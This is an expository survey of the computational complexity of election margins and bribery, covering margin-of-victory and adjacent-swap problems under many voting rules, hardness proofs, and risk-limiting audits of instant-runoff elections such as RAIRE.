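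Plurality with runoff takes more care because the attacker can unseat d in two ways, by keeping d out of the runoff or by letting d in and making d lose. For the second way, Xia's algorithm tries every rival c and every number of first places that might get c into the runoff. Any other rival with more first places than that has to give some up. The algorithm takes them first from ballots that rank d above c, since moving c to the top of such a ballot also switches it from d to c in the runoff.

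### Rules based on head-to-head votes

Under Copeland and maximin, an attacker may need to improve a rival's results against many other candidates at once. Xia's proof for maximin starts from the same NP-complete problem as the proof for bribery under approval voting. The problem is to decide whether some q/3 triples from a given list contain each of q objects exactly once.

Each object becomes a candidate, and each triple becomes a ballot that ranks only those three candidates below a rival c. The current winner is d, and the attacker may change q/3 ballots. The other ballots are chosen so that c loses to each of the q candidates by 2q/3 − 1 votes and can catch d only by cutting each loss to a single vote. Moving c to the top of a ballot cuts c's loss by two votes only against candidates that the ballot ranked above c. So each of the q candidates can be below c on at most one of the changed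 ballots. Each changed ballot has three places below c, which makes q places in total, so each candidate must fill exactly one. The chosen triples therefore contain each object exactly once, which solves the puzzle.

The problem becomes easy again if only a few ballots may change. As in the earlier method for bribery, a computer can try every set of k voters and, for each rival, put that rival first and d last on all k ballots. Under these two rules, the margin is therefore easy to compute in close elections, where people most want to know it.

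Larger margins can be approximated. Under maximin, a candidate's score is the votes for them minus the votes against them in their worst head-to-head contest. Changing one ballot moves any score by at most 2, so it cuts the winner d's lead over the best rival by at most 4. If the lead is 12, at least 3 ballots must change. Six are always enough, because we can take six ballots that rank d above the opponent who gives d their worst result, then put the rival first and d last on each. This lowers d's score by at least 12 and doesn't lower the rival's. The margin is therefore between 3 and 6, and in general the method's answer is at most twice the true margin.

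The guarantee for Copeland is much looser. The answer can be 10 times too large with 16 candidates and 6 times too large with four. Xia considers this good enough in practice because political elections have few candidates. That seems generous, since a factor of 6 can be the difference between a margin close enough for a recount and a landslide.

### Why a single ballot is already hard under STV

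Under STV, even deciding whether one ballot could change the winner is NP-complete. Xia proved this by turning the single manipulator's problem, which Bartholdi and Orlin had shown to be NP-complete under STV, into a question about a margin. The proof confirmed a conjecture that Magrino, Rivest and Shen made in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (2011; IRV is instant-runoff voting).

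Four voters cast honest ballots. Two rank the candidates a, b, c, one ranks them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. A fifth voter wants c to win and can achieve this by voting c, a, b, because b then drops out and c beats a by 3 votes to 2. If we add a candidate d directly below c on each honest ballot and replace the fifth voter with five voters who all rank d first, d wins with 5 of the 9 first places.

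Suppose one of d's five supporters switches to c, a, b, d. Then d has 4 first places, a and c have 2 each, and b has 1. First b drops out, then a, and all of their ballots reach c before d, so c beats d by 5 to 4. A switch to b, c, a, d would elect b in the original election, but here c would drop out first, and the ballot c, d, b, a would pass to d, who would have a majority again.

The same construction works for any number n − 1 of honest ballots, as long as c is first on at least one. It then adds n ballots with d on top.

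- If the manipulator has a ballot that elects c, one of d's supporters can cast it with d added at the bottom. Since d still has n − 1 of the 2n − 1 first places, d survives to the last round. The other n ballots play out the original election, which c wins, and all n of them rank c above d.
- If some single changed ballot unseats d, then d still had at least n − 1 first places and reached the last round. The opponent there must have been c, because on the honest ballot with c first, d comes ahead of everyone else, which leaves any other opponent with at most n − 1 votes. To beat d, c needs all n − 1 honest ballots and the changed one as well. With d struck out, the changed ballot is one that elects c in the original election.

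A fast test for whether the margin is 1 would therefore also solve the manipulation problem quickly. The proof for ranked pairs is similar, with two added candidates.

This also limits approximation. An algorithm whose answer is always at least the true margin and less than twice it would answer 1 exactly when the margin is 1, so it would solve the hard problem of deciding whether the margin is 1. Xia states the result for a factor of exactly 2, but this argument doesn't prove that, because the algorithm could then answer 2 whether the margin was 1 or 2.

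### Schulze, cups and rules with several winners

Reisch, Rothe and Schend (2014), in *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections*, proved the margin problem NP-complete for two more rules, cup and Schulze. A cup is a knockout tournament of head-to-head votes with a fixed schedule. Schulze's rule compares candidates through chains of head-to-head wins. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and a candidate wins if their strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

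They also asked how hard it is to decide whether the margin is exactly k. The answer is yes only if k ballots are enough and k − 1 are not. The first condition has a short proof if it is true, and the second has a short disproof if it is false. For Schulze, cup and Copeland elections, the question is complete for the class DP, whose problems combine one question from NP with one from coNP. It is therefore at least as hard as the ordinary question of whether k ballots are enough, and probably harder.

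When a rule always elects one winner, computing the margin is the same problem as destructive bribery. Reisch and colleagues show that the two problems can differ in complexity if a rule may return several tied winners. Under the rule they constructed, a fixed candidate p always wins, together with whoever wins a cup among the others. No candidate is ever the sole winner, so the bribery problem, which is to stop someone from being the sole winner, is trivial. But the margin counts the ballots needed to change the set of winners, which means changing who wins the cup, and that is NP-complete. The rule is contrived, since p wins whatever the voters do. Reisch and colleagues left open whether the two problems can also differ in this way under a rule that treats all candidates alike.

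### What auditors do with the margin

A risk-limiting audit checks paper ballots after an election and has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting the result if the reported winner is wrong. About 15 US states require or authorise such audits, according to *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023).

One kind of audit draws ballots at random and compares each with its electronic record. If the reported winner is wrong, the number of wrong records must be at least the margin of victory. If that margin is a share μ of all ballots, the chance that s randomly drawn ballots contain no mismatch is then at most (1 − μ)ˢ. So if every record matches, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of confirming a wrong winner can stop after 29 ballots when the margin is 10%, 299 when it is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. Real audits use more refined statistics that allow for some mismatches,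 and they move to a full hand count if there are too many.

The sample size an audit needs depends on the margin as a share of the ballots and hardly at all on how many people voted. An auditor who overestimates the margin draws too few ballots and runs a larger risk than intended, while underestimating it only wastes effort.

### Instant-runoff margins in practice

The last-round margin is an easy but not always reliable estimate of how many votes must change to alter the winner of an instant-runoff election. It is half the gap between the last two candidates, rounded up. Many jurisdictions use it to decide whether to hold a recount. In the Australian seat of Fairfax in 2013, it was 4 votes, and a recount followed.

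*Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) shows how the last-round margin can mislead. In the seat of Balmain, New South Wales, in 2011, the Greens beat the Liberals in the last round by 19,141 votes to 16,664, a last-round margin of 1,239 (half the difference, rounded up). One round earlier, the Greens had led Labor by only 14,584 votes to 13,809. Changing 388 ballots would have eliminated the Greens instead of Labor, so the true margin was at most 388.

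A program could find the exact margin by computing the fewest ballots that would have to change to produce each possible order of elimination. With 36 candidates there are about 3.7 × 10⁴¹ orders. Magrino and colleagues found a way to skip most of them by working backwards from the last round. This works because the tallies in any round depend only on which candidates remain, not on the order in which the others were eliminated.

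In one of their examples, 40 ballots rank the candidates a, c, b, d, 21 rank them b, c, a, d, 20 have c first and a second, and 5 rank them d, b, c, a. First d is eliminated, then c, and a beats b by 60 to 26. Tying that last round would take 17 changed ballots, but 3 are enough to make a lose. If three of d's five supporters put c second instead of b, then b and c tie on 23 after d is eliminated. By convention the attacker decides ties, so b can be eliminated next. Then c gets all of b's ballots and beats a by 46 to 40.

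The improved search by Blom and colleagues finds the 3 as follows:

1. The last-round margin shows that 17 changes are enough, so any branch that needs 17 or more can go.
2. For b to win, a must leave before b. But a always has at least 40 ballots, and only 26 rank b above a, so this takes at least 7 changes. The same count for d gives 18, which rules d out. For c it gives 0, so the search turns to c.
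3. If c beats b in the last round, a must leave while c has at most 20 ballots, which takes at least 10 changes. If c beats a in the last round, b must leave earlier. Since b has 21 ballots and c at most 20, this takes at least 1 change.
4. Following the cheaper branch leads to the order d, b, a, c. A linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity subject to inequalities, finds that this order takes exactly 3 changes. Every other open branch needs at least 7, so the margin is 3.

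Magrino and colleagues' search solved 20 linear programs in this example, one at almost every branch. The simple counts in steps 2 and 3 reduce that number to 5.

The difference between the two methods matters far more with many candidates. The 2011 program solved 24 of 25 US elections but failed on the 2007 race for mayor of San Francisco, which had 18 candidates. The published version of the improved method (Blom, Teague and colleagues, 2016) solved that race in under two seconds, while the older program had not finished after 72 hours. The improved method also computed exact margins for 29 US elections with up to 36 candidates in less than six seconds each, and for all 93 seats in the 2015 New South Wales state election in less than 0.04 seconds each. It solved all but 10 of 261 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, within half an hour.

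In 115 of the 122 US and New South Wales elections, the last-round margin was the true margin. The exceptions were these:

| Election | Candidates | Ballots | True margin | Last-round margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen City Council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 35 | 162 |
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 1,111 | 3,650 |
| Oakland City Council, District 3, 2012 | 7 | 26,761 | 386 | 684 |
| Lismore, 2015 | 6 | 47,208 | 209 | 1,173 |
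| Maitland, 2015 | 6 | 47,933 | 4,012 | 5,446 |
| Ballina, 2015 | 7 | 47,865 | 1,130 | 1,267 |
| Willoughby, 2015 | 6 | 47,370 | 10,160 | 10,247 |

The error can undermine an audit. In the Pierce County race, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk and relies on the last-round margin would stop after 256 matching ballots, but the true margin requires 842. If 1,111 records were wrong, a sample of 256 would miss all of them about 40% of the time.

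Faster methods give bounds instead of exact margins. *Estimating the Margin of Victory for Instant-Runoff Voting* (Cary, 2011) calculates, for each round, the fewest vote changes that would eliminate the winner. The smallest of these numbers is an upper bound on the margin. For audits, a lower bound is more useful. Blom and colleagues report that an earlier polynomial-time lower bound matched the exact margin in 18 of 31 elections, but in the others it was too low by 0.6% to 19% of all votes cast.

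The search also works if ballots can only be added or only be removed, which corresponds to control of voters. In the Aspen council race, adding 70 ballots could have changed the winner, whereas the estimate from the last round was 323. This version suits cases such as the 2013 Senate election in Western Australia, where officials lost 1,375 ballots and the state had to vote again. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) extended the method from single seats to the overall outcome of a parliamentary election by searching only a chosen set of alternative winners.

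More recent data also suggest that surprises are uncommon. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) studied 106 single-winner races in New York City and Alaska and asked how many added ballots each loser would have needed to win. In 104 of the races, the order of elimination matched the order of closeness to winning among candidates who needed less than 20% in extra votes. Since the study counted only added ballots, it doesn't give margins of victory.

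### Audits that don't need the exact margin

An auditor could confirm an instant-runoff result by checking every elimination in turn, but this often takes far too much work. For example, if two minor candidates had five and six votes, it would be very hard to confirm which was eliminated first, even though their order does not affect who wins.

*RAIRE* (2019) instead picks a set of simpler claims that together imply the reported winner won, and audits those. Stuckey (2025) gives an example in a talk also called *RAIRE*. Alice has 100 first places, and only 80 ballots rank Bob above her, so Alice always has more votes than Bob while both are in the race. This rules out every elimination order in which Bob outlasts her. The program looks for claims that rule out all orders with a different winner and take the fewest ballots to check.

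In simulated audits of the 2013 race for mayor of Minneapolis, where the margin was 9%, this took about 0.3% of the ballots at a 5% risk limit, whereas confirming the elimination order would have taken a full count. In the 2010 race for mayor of San Leandro, where the margin was 0.5%, the method saved nothing over a full count. These simulations sampled paper ballots without comparing them with individual electronic records, and audits without that comparison generally need a larger sample. According to Stuckey, Colorado has audited its instant-runoff elections with RAIRE since 2023.

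RAIRE needs an electronic record of each ballot to choose its claims, so it can't check hand-counted elections. A newer method, AWAIRE, uses the sampled ballots to choose which claims to test. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (2024) made it practical for elections with more than 50 candidates.

STV with several seats is harder. Candidates who reach a quota take a seat and pass on their surplus votes, so later tallies depend on when each winner was seated. In August 2025, Stuckey said that no risk-limiting audit yet existed for more than two seats. *STV Audit Graphs* (Heitzmann 2026) proposes one. The method maps every path the count could take if an attacker changed up to a given number of ballots in each round. Because this limit applies to each round separately, the map includes more paths than a real attacker could cause. If all paths end with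 the same winners, the margin is larger than the limit, under some technical conditions on the transfers of surplus votes.

For a Senate election in Victoria, Australia, with 65 candidates, six seats and 4.1 million ballots, Heitzmann obtained a lower bound of 11,500 ballots on the margin, and earlier software gave an upper bound of 16,021. The margin is therefore between 0.28% and 0.39% of the ballots, which is precise enough to plan an audit.

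### Hardness as protection and as an obstacle

Computational hardness hinders bribers, but it also hinders auditors, who need to compute the margin of victory. Rivest and colleagues therefore list the "desired complexity" as low for the margin and high for bribery and manipulation. As Xia notes, evidence that election attacks are typically easy to compute weakens complexity as a defence but is good news for auditors.

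Evidence from real elections suggests that auditors can compute the margin for instant-runoff voting in practice, even though the problem is NP-hard. The hardness proof concerns the worst case and requires an unbounded number of candidates. With a few dozen candidates, a program can find the margin within seconds, along with a set of ballot changes that would alter the result. NP-hardness therefore gives little protection against an attacker who has the same data as the auditor.

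Most bribers know less than that because votes are secret. This protection disappears if an attacker breaks into the counting system after the polls close and can read the records before altering them.

An auditor needs an approximation algorithm that gives a lower bound on the margin, while an attacker needs one that gives a list of ballots certain to unseat the winner when changed. The attacker may accept a list somewhat longer than necessary. Xia's maximin algorithm meets both needs, because changing the ballots it picks unseats the winner, and half their number is a lower bound on the margin.

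## How hard is it to compute how many adjacent swaps are needed?

Under STV, it is NP-complete to decide whether one changed ballot could unseat the winner, but it is easy to decide whether one adjacent swap could. With m candidates, a ballot can be changed in m! − 1 ways, but only m − 1 of these are adjacent swaps. A computer can therefore try all n(m − 1) swaps across n ballots and recount the votes after each.

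With 100 voters and ten candidates, there are 900 single swaps, about 400,000 combinations of two and about 120 million combinations of three. Checking whether a winner survives one, two or three swaps is therefore feasible under any rule whose winner can be computed quickly. For ten swaps there are about 10²³ combinations, so finding a larger radius requires a more efficient method. Such a method exists for some rules, but for others it's unknown whether there is one.

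### The algorithm for scoring rules

Shiryaev and colleagues found a fast algorithm for computing the number of swaps needed under every scoring rule. The winner c stops being the only winner once some rival a has at least as many points. For each rival a, the algorithm computes how far a given number of swaps can cut c's lead over a. Only swaps that move c down or a up can help.

1. For each ballot and each number d, find the largest cut that d swaps on that ballot can make. To do this, try every way of dividing the d swaps between moving c down and moving a up.
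2. Go through the ballots in order and record the smallest lead c can have after d swaps on the ballots so far. For each d, try every way of dividing the swaps between the current ballot and the earlier ones.
3. The smallest d that brings the lead to zero after the last ballot is the number of swaps a needs. The radius is the smallest such number among all rivals.

This is dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up from smaller versions of it. In the three-voter Borda election, the ballots are b, w, c, d, e, f and w, b, f, e, d, c and w, f, e, b, d, c, and w leads b by 14 points to 11. The first step gives these cuts in w's lead over b:

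| Swaps on the ballot | Ballot 1 | Ballot 2 | Ballot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The second step combines them into the smallest lead that w can have:

| Ballots that may change | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ballot 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ballots 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 0 |

So b needs two swaps. The next rival, f, is 7 points behind, and a swap cuts a lead by at most 2 points, so f needs at least four. The radius is 2.

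The computation stays fast in larger elections. With 100 voters and ten candidates, the radius is at most 500, so the table for one rival has about 50,000 entries. On each ballot, 17 pairs of candidates include c or a, so filling each entry means comparing at most 18 ways of dividing the swaps. All nine rivals take about eight million comparisons, which a computer can do in well under a second.

### A shortcut for Borda

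Under Borda, swapping c and a cuts c's lead over a by two points, and any other useful swap cuts it by one. Each ballot that ranks c above a allows one two-point swap, which takes fewer swaps to reach when fewer candidates stand between them. Shiryaev and colleagues therefore sort these ballots by the number of candidates between c and a, fewest first, and move c down past a on one ballot after another. Any remaining swaps can move c further down or a further up on any ballot.

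In the three-voter election, w is directly above b on the second ballot. Swapping them cuts w's lead over b from 3 points to 1. One more swap, such as w with f on the third ballot, ties w and b at 12 points.

The nine-voter Borda election used earlier to compute a margin shows that the choice of unit can change which rival is the main threat. Five voters rank the candidates d, a, c, b and four rank them b, d, a, c, so d wins.

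| Rival | d's lead | Candidates between d and the rival where d is higher | Swaps needed | Changed ballots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | none, on nine ballots | 5 | 3 |
| b | 11 | two, on five ballots | 9 | 2 |
| c | 18 | one, on nine ballots | 12 | more than 2 |

The radius is 5, because a is directly below d on every ballot and each swap cuts d's lead over a by two. The margin is 2, because b gains most from a rewritten ballot. An official should therefore look at b if the concern is misread ballots and at a if it is hesitant voters.

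The shortcut doesn't work for every scoring rule, because under some rules a swap may help a rival only in combination with others. Under 5-approval, for example, a rival ranked eighth on a ballot gains no points from the first two upward swaps and one point from the third.

### The Condorcet rule

The radius is also easy to compute for a Condorcet winner. Suppose c beats a by 60 votes to 40. Moving c below a on 10 of the 60 ballots creates a tie. On each ballot, this takes one more swap than the number of candidates between them, so the total is smallest for the 10 ballots where they are closest. The radius is the smallest such total over all rivals.

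This method assumes that c is beaten once c is no longer the only winner. Shiryaev and colleagues use a version of the Condorcet rule in which everybody wins if there is no Condorcet winner, so c stops winning only if another candidate becomes the Condorcet winner. If the election starts without a Condorcet winner, the attacker must find the candidate other than c who needs the fewest swaps to become one.

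Computing how many adjacent swaps a candidate needs to become the Condorcet winner is essentially the problem of finding the winner under Dodgson's rule, which Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved NP-hard in 1989. The candidate may need extra votes against several opponents at once, and moving up on one ballot can gain votes against some of them but not others. Finding the combination of moves that uses the fewest swaps can be very hard when there are many candidates.

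Shiryaev and colleagues don't find the version with several winners appealing, and its difficulty comes from an odd convention. If instead nobody wins when there is no Condorcet winner, c loses as soon as c fails to beat one rival, and the problem is easy again.

### Electing a candidate by swaps

Elkind and colleagues proved that constructive swap bribery, in which the briber wants to elect a particular candidate, is NP-hard for Borda, Copeland and maximin. *Generalized Distance Bribery* (Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rey, 2019) showed that for Borda it remains NP-complete when every swap costs one unit. With the same prices, the problem is in P if the briber instead wants to stop the current Borda winner from winning.

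Baumeister and colleagues found the same contrast under a much simpler rule, which gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last place and 1 for every place in between. Their proof that electing a chosen candidate p is hard again uses the problem of choosing t triples that contain each of 3t objects exactly once. Each object is a rival who must lose one point for p to win. Each triple has three ballots, and each ballot ranks one of the triple's three rivals first and p second to last.

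The budget lets p move to the top of exactly 2t ballots and leaves 3t swaps. If p moves to the top of a triple's first two ballots, the objects that were at the top lose a point each. The third object loses a point if the candidate in second place, a helper, moves to the top of the third ballot. But this helper already has as many points as it can have if p is to win, so it has to drop to last place on the second ballot. This gives a point to another helper, who must drop to last place on the first ballot, where a weak candidate can safely take the point. Each of these three changes takes one swap. The budget therefore covers t triples, and p wins only if they contain every object.

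*Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Swap Bribery* (Dorn and Schlotter, 2010) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the fewest adjacent swaps that elect a given candidate under k-approval. A swap changes the scores only if it exchanges the candidates in places k and k + 1, which moves one point from the first to the second.

### What happens when swaps have different prices

The radius counts all swaps equally. Swap bribery gives each swap its own price, so less likely errors can have higher prices. Elkind and colleagues proved that the cheapest way to turn one ballot into another still swaps only the pairs of candidates that the two ballots rank in opposite orders, each exactly once, so the total price is the sum of the prices of those pairs. But finding the cheapest way to stop a winner can be hard when swaps have different prices.

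Shiryaev and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for k-approval when k is part of the input, even with two voters. Their proof starts from a result of Elkind and colleagues that it is NP-hard to find the cheapest way to move a candidate p into the top k places of a single ballot. They put a new candidate c on top of this ballot and add a second ballot that ranks c first and p second. Under (k+1)-approval, c has 2 points. Changing the second ballot or moving c is too expensive, so only p can catch up, and only by reaching the top k + 1 places of the first ballot. Finding the cheapest way to stop c is therefore as hard as finding the cheapest way to move p into the top k places of the original ballot.

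Moving a candidate p into the top k places on even one ballot can be hard, because the attacker has to choose which k − 1 candidates share those places and pay for every pair whose order changes. Swapping p with one candidate may cost more than first making several cheaper swaps. If k is small and fixed, a computer can try every set of top candidates, keeping the original order within the set and among the other candidates. With 40 candidates there are 9,880 sets of three, but about 1.4 × 10¹¹ sets of 20.

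Shiryaev and colleagues conjectured that preventing the current winner from winning is hard when swaps have unequal prices, both for Borda and for k-approval with any fixed k of at least 2. Baumeister and colleagues confirmed this for Borda but refuted it for k-approval by trying every set. Their Borda proof is a reduction from the problem of finding a given number of points on each side of a two-sided network, such that every chosen point on one side is linked to every chosen point on the other. The problem is hard even when only one voter may change their ballot, and also when all voters have the same prices.

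The problem is hard because swaps within a ballot can have different prices. If each voter charges a flat rate per swap, the table method still works for Borda, even if rates differ between voters. The table records the lowest total price for cutting the lead by each number of points.

But if ballots also have weights, so that some count several times, the problem becomes NP-complete for Bucklin with just two candidates, according to *Complexity of Manipulation, Bribery, and Campaign Management in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2013). With two candidates, each ballot allows only one swap, so this follows from the earlier result on bribery with both prices and weights.

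Shiryaev and colleagues showed that the problem is hard for Copeland, STV and ranked pairs when swaps can have different prices. They reduced from the necessary winner problem, the problem of deciding whether a candidate wins however incomplete ballots are completed. In their reduction, swapping two candidates is free if the voter's incomplete ballot leaves their order open, and too expensive otherwise.

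The footrule distance, another way to weigh errors, adds up how many places each candidate moves. Turning a, b, c, d, e into a, d, c, b, e takes three adjacent swaps, but the footrule distance is 4 because b and d each move two places. The footrule distance between two ballots is at least the swap distance and at most twice as large, so the number of footrule units needed to unseat a winner lies between the radius and twice the radius. Baumeister and colleagues showed that this number is easy to compute for the scoring rules they studied, including Borda and k-approval.

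### Moving only the winner

In destructive shift bribery, the attacker may only move the winner c down, as a negative campaign might. Under Borda, this restriction does not increase the number of swaps needed, because the shortcut only moves c down, and c can keep moving down until it has no points left. If each swap costs one unit, the minimum cost of a successful attack therefore equals the radius.

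Under veto, an attacker who can only move c may need many more swaps than the radius. With 100 voters and ten candidates, the greatest possible radius is 11. It occurs, for example, when c is first on every ballot and the rival who is last least often is last on 11 of them. The attacker then has to move c from first place to last, which takes nine swaps per ballot. Each such move cuts c's lead over the rival by two points if the rival was last on that ballot, so the attacker needs six ballots and 54 swaps.

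Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski found fast algorithms for this problem for Borda, k-approval, Bucklin and maximin, even if each voter sets their own price for moving c down each number of places. For maximin, the algorithm tries every pair of a rival who might overtake c and an opponent who might give c its worst head-to-head result. On each ballot, c should stay in place or move to directly below one of those two, because moving c any further wastes money. The algorithm then uses a table to record the cheapest way to put c below each of them on a given number of ballots.

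The problem is hard for Copeland even when each place moved counts as one unit. The proof uses the NP-complete problem of finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other. Each point and each link becomes a candidate, and each link has a ballot that ranks c first, then the link's two end points, then the link. Moving c down three places on this ballot puts c behind all three. One such move makes c lose to the link, but c loses to a point only after falling behind it on k − 1 ballots.

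For k = 4, the attacker has 18 swaps, enough to change six ballots, and needs c to lose 10 more head-to-head contests. Changing six ballots makes c lose to six links. The other four losses must be to points, and each of those points has to appear on three of the six ballots. This is possible only if the six links join four points that are all linked to each other.

This result does not settle how hard the radius is to compute under Copeland, because for the radius the attacker may also move rivals up. Having more options can make it easier to find the attack with the fewest swaps.

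### Rules that eliminate candidates

*Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections* (Maushagen, Neveling and colleagues, 2018) proves that shift bribery is NP-complete for six voting rules that eliminate candidates in rounds, including STV and plurality with runoff. This holds whether the aim is to make a candidate win or to prevent a candidate from winning.

Their proof for stopping an STV winner p uses the problem of choosing triples again. In its smallest version, with six objects and six triples, 168 voters rank 20 candidates. These are p, a challenger w, the objects, the triples and six dummies. The attacker moves p down one place on two ballots that rank p first and a triple second. If the two triples together contain all six objects, the count changes as follows:

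| | p | w | Each object | Each of the two triples | Each other triple | Each dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, round 1 | 42 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Original, round 2 | 78 | 12 | 13 | out | out | out |
| Original, round 3 | 90 | out | 13 | out | out | out |
| Changed, round 1 | 40 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Changed, round 2 | 64 | 12 | 11 | 13 | out | out |
| Changed, round 3 | 64 | 78 | out | 13 | out | out |
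| Changed, round 4 | 78 | 90 | out | out | out | out |

In the original count, every triple drops out in the first round and its ballots pass to its objects, which then overtake w. After the two swaps, the two chosen triples survive the first round, so each object receives fewer ballots, falls behind w and drops out. The objects' ballots then pass to w, and w beats p. If the chosen triples leave out even one object, that object still has 13 votes in the second round, and p wins. So the attacker must solve the puzzle to know which ballots to change.

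Two adjacent swaps among 168 ballots are enough to make the winner, p, lose, even though p had 42 first places and nobody else had more than 12. The last-round margin is no better a guide to robustness here, since p had 90 votes in the original third round and each remaining rival had 13.

The proof for STV makes every other move of p too expensive, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is when every swap costs the same. The hardness result for plurality with runoff is surprising, because Xia showed that the margin of victory, which counts changed ballots instead of swaps, is easy to compute for this rule. The two papers treat ties differently, which may partly explain the contrast. In Maushagen and colleagues' version, everyone who ties for second place reaches the runoff, so the runoff can have more than two candidates.

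### Changing the set of winners

If an election ends in a tie, the radius is 0 no matter how stable the tie is. Schend (2015), in *From Election Fraud to Finding the Dream Team*, therefore defined the swap margin of victory, the smallest number of adjacent swaps that changes the set of winners. If there is only one winner, this margin equals the radius.

Under Borda, or any other rule that gives fewer points for each lower place, the swap margin of a tied election is 1, because any swap that moves one of the tied winners changes that candidate's score and breaks up the tie. Under k-approval, the tied winners may all be several places away from the boundary between places k and k + 1, so more swaps may be needed. Schend's algorithm checks whether the attacker can make one of the tied winners gain or lose a point, or make another candidate a winner.

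Schend also proved that the swap margin problem is NP-complete for cup elections, which are knockout tournaments of head-to-head votes. This appears to be the clearest case of a standard single-winner rule for which the radius itself is hard to compute. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether k points are enough to touch every link in a network where every point has three links. Each link becomes a first-round match between two candidates. Each point gets a ballot on which 11 swaps reverse the order of the two candidates in each of its three matches and lift a challenger above the current winner. The challenger can win the cup with 11k swaps only if changing k such ballots reverses the result of every first-round match.

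### Elections with few candidates

These hardness results all need many candidates. Elkind and colleagues gave a method that works for any rule that treats voters alike and whose winner can be computed quickly. It lists every possible collection of n ballots, where n is the number of voters, finds the fewest swaps needed to reach each one, and picks the collection with the desired winner that needs the fewest. For a fixed number of candidates this takes polynomial time, but it is practical only for very few candidates. With 100 voters there are about 97 million collections for three candidates and more than 10²⁴ for four.

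When every swap counts equally, there is a better method, because voters with the same ballot are interchangeable. The attacker only has to choose how many voters to move from each ranking to each other ranking, and how many to leave unchanged. With four candidates there are 24 rankings, so there are 576 numbers to choose, however many people vote. The total number of swaps is a weighted sum of these numbers, and a condition such as "a beats b" is a linear inequality in them.

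For Copeland, a program can go through the 729 patterns of head-to-head results among four candidates. For each pattern in which c isn't the sole winner, it solves an integer program, which is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. For STV, it goes through the elimination orders instead. Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time. The radius is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates under both rules, and under maximin and Bucklin by similar arguments. However, the number of variables grows very quickly with the number of candidates, reaching 518,400 with six.

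This method fails if voters charge different prices, because voters with the same ballot are then no longer interchangeable. Dušan Knop, Martin Koutecký and Matthias Mnich found a fixed-parameter algorithm for swap bribery with few candidates. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski point out that this algorithm extends to destructive shift bribery under Copeland.

Having few voters or a small budget helps much less. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski proved that destructive shift bribery under Copeland is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of voters, the budget or the number of changed ballots alone. This is strong evidence that the problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable in any one of them, although it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters and the budget combined.

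### Results by rule and price

The main open question is how hard the radius is to compute under several voting rules. Shiryaev and colleagues left this open for Copeland and maximin in 2013, and Schend's table still listed Copeland, Schulze, Bucklin and fallback voting (a combination of Bucklin and approval voting) as open in 2015. Nobody appears to have settled any of these cases for a single winner since. For elected committees, *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* reports polynomial-time algorithms only for a few simple rules, but a hardness result for committees need not apply to a single winner.

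In the table, "easy" means in P and "hard" means NP-hard. A dash marks a combination that these papers don't settle. The second column covers the problem of computing the radius.

| Rule | Stop the winner, one unit per swap | Stop the winner, any prices | Stop the winner by moving only them | Elect a candidate, one unit per swap | Elect a candidate, any prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
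| k-approval, fixed k ≥ 2 | easy | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| k-approval, k part of the input | easy | hard | easy | easy | hard |
| 2 points for first, 0 for last, 1 otherwise | easy | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Borda | easy | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Condorcet rule | easy | – | easy | hard | hard |
| Bucklin | open | hard | easy | – | hard |
| Maximin | open | – | easy | – | hard |
| Copeland | open | hard | hard, even at one unit per swap | – | hard |
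| STV | – | hard | hard | – | hard |
| Cup | hard | hard | – | hard | hard |

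## What if the votes are only partly known?

Vote distance and swap distance both start from a complete profile, but sometimes the profile is only partly known. Some voters may not have voted yet, or may have ranked only the candidates they know. A candidate may have entered the race after voters ranked the others. The profiles to check are then all the complete profiles that fit the known facts, however many swaps apart they are.

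Konczak and Lang introduced the usual terms in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*. An incomplete ballot orders some pairs of candidates and leaves others open. A completion turns every ballot into a full ranking without contradicting any known comparison. A possible winner wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins in all of them. As more comparisons become known, the set of possible winners can only shrink and the set of necessary winners can only grow.

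A ballot can have gaps because others know only part of the voter's full ranking, or because the voter refuses to compare some candidates. Completions suit the first case better, because one of them is the voter's real ranking. A necessary winner is then certain to win under the full ballots.

### One incomplete ballot

Suppose two voters rank a, b, c and a third ranks b, c, a. The fourth has said only that they prefer b to a, which leaves three completions:

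| Fourth ballot | Borda points for a, b, c | Borda winner | First places for a, b, c | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | 5, 6, 1 | b | 2, 2, 0 | a and b tie |
| b, c, a | 4, 6, 2 | b | 2, 2, 0 | a and b tie |
| c, b, a | 4, 5, 3 | b | 2, 1, 1 | a |

Under Borda, b is a necessary winner, so the organisers don't need to ask the fourth voter anything more. Under plurality, a is a necessary winner if a tie counts as winning, and otherwise there is no necessary winner.

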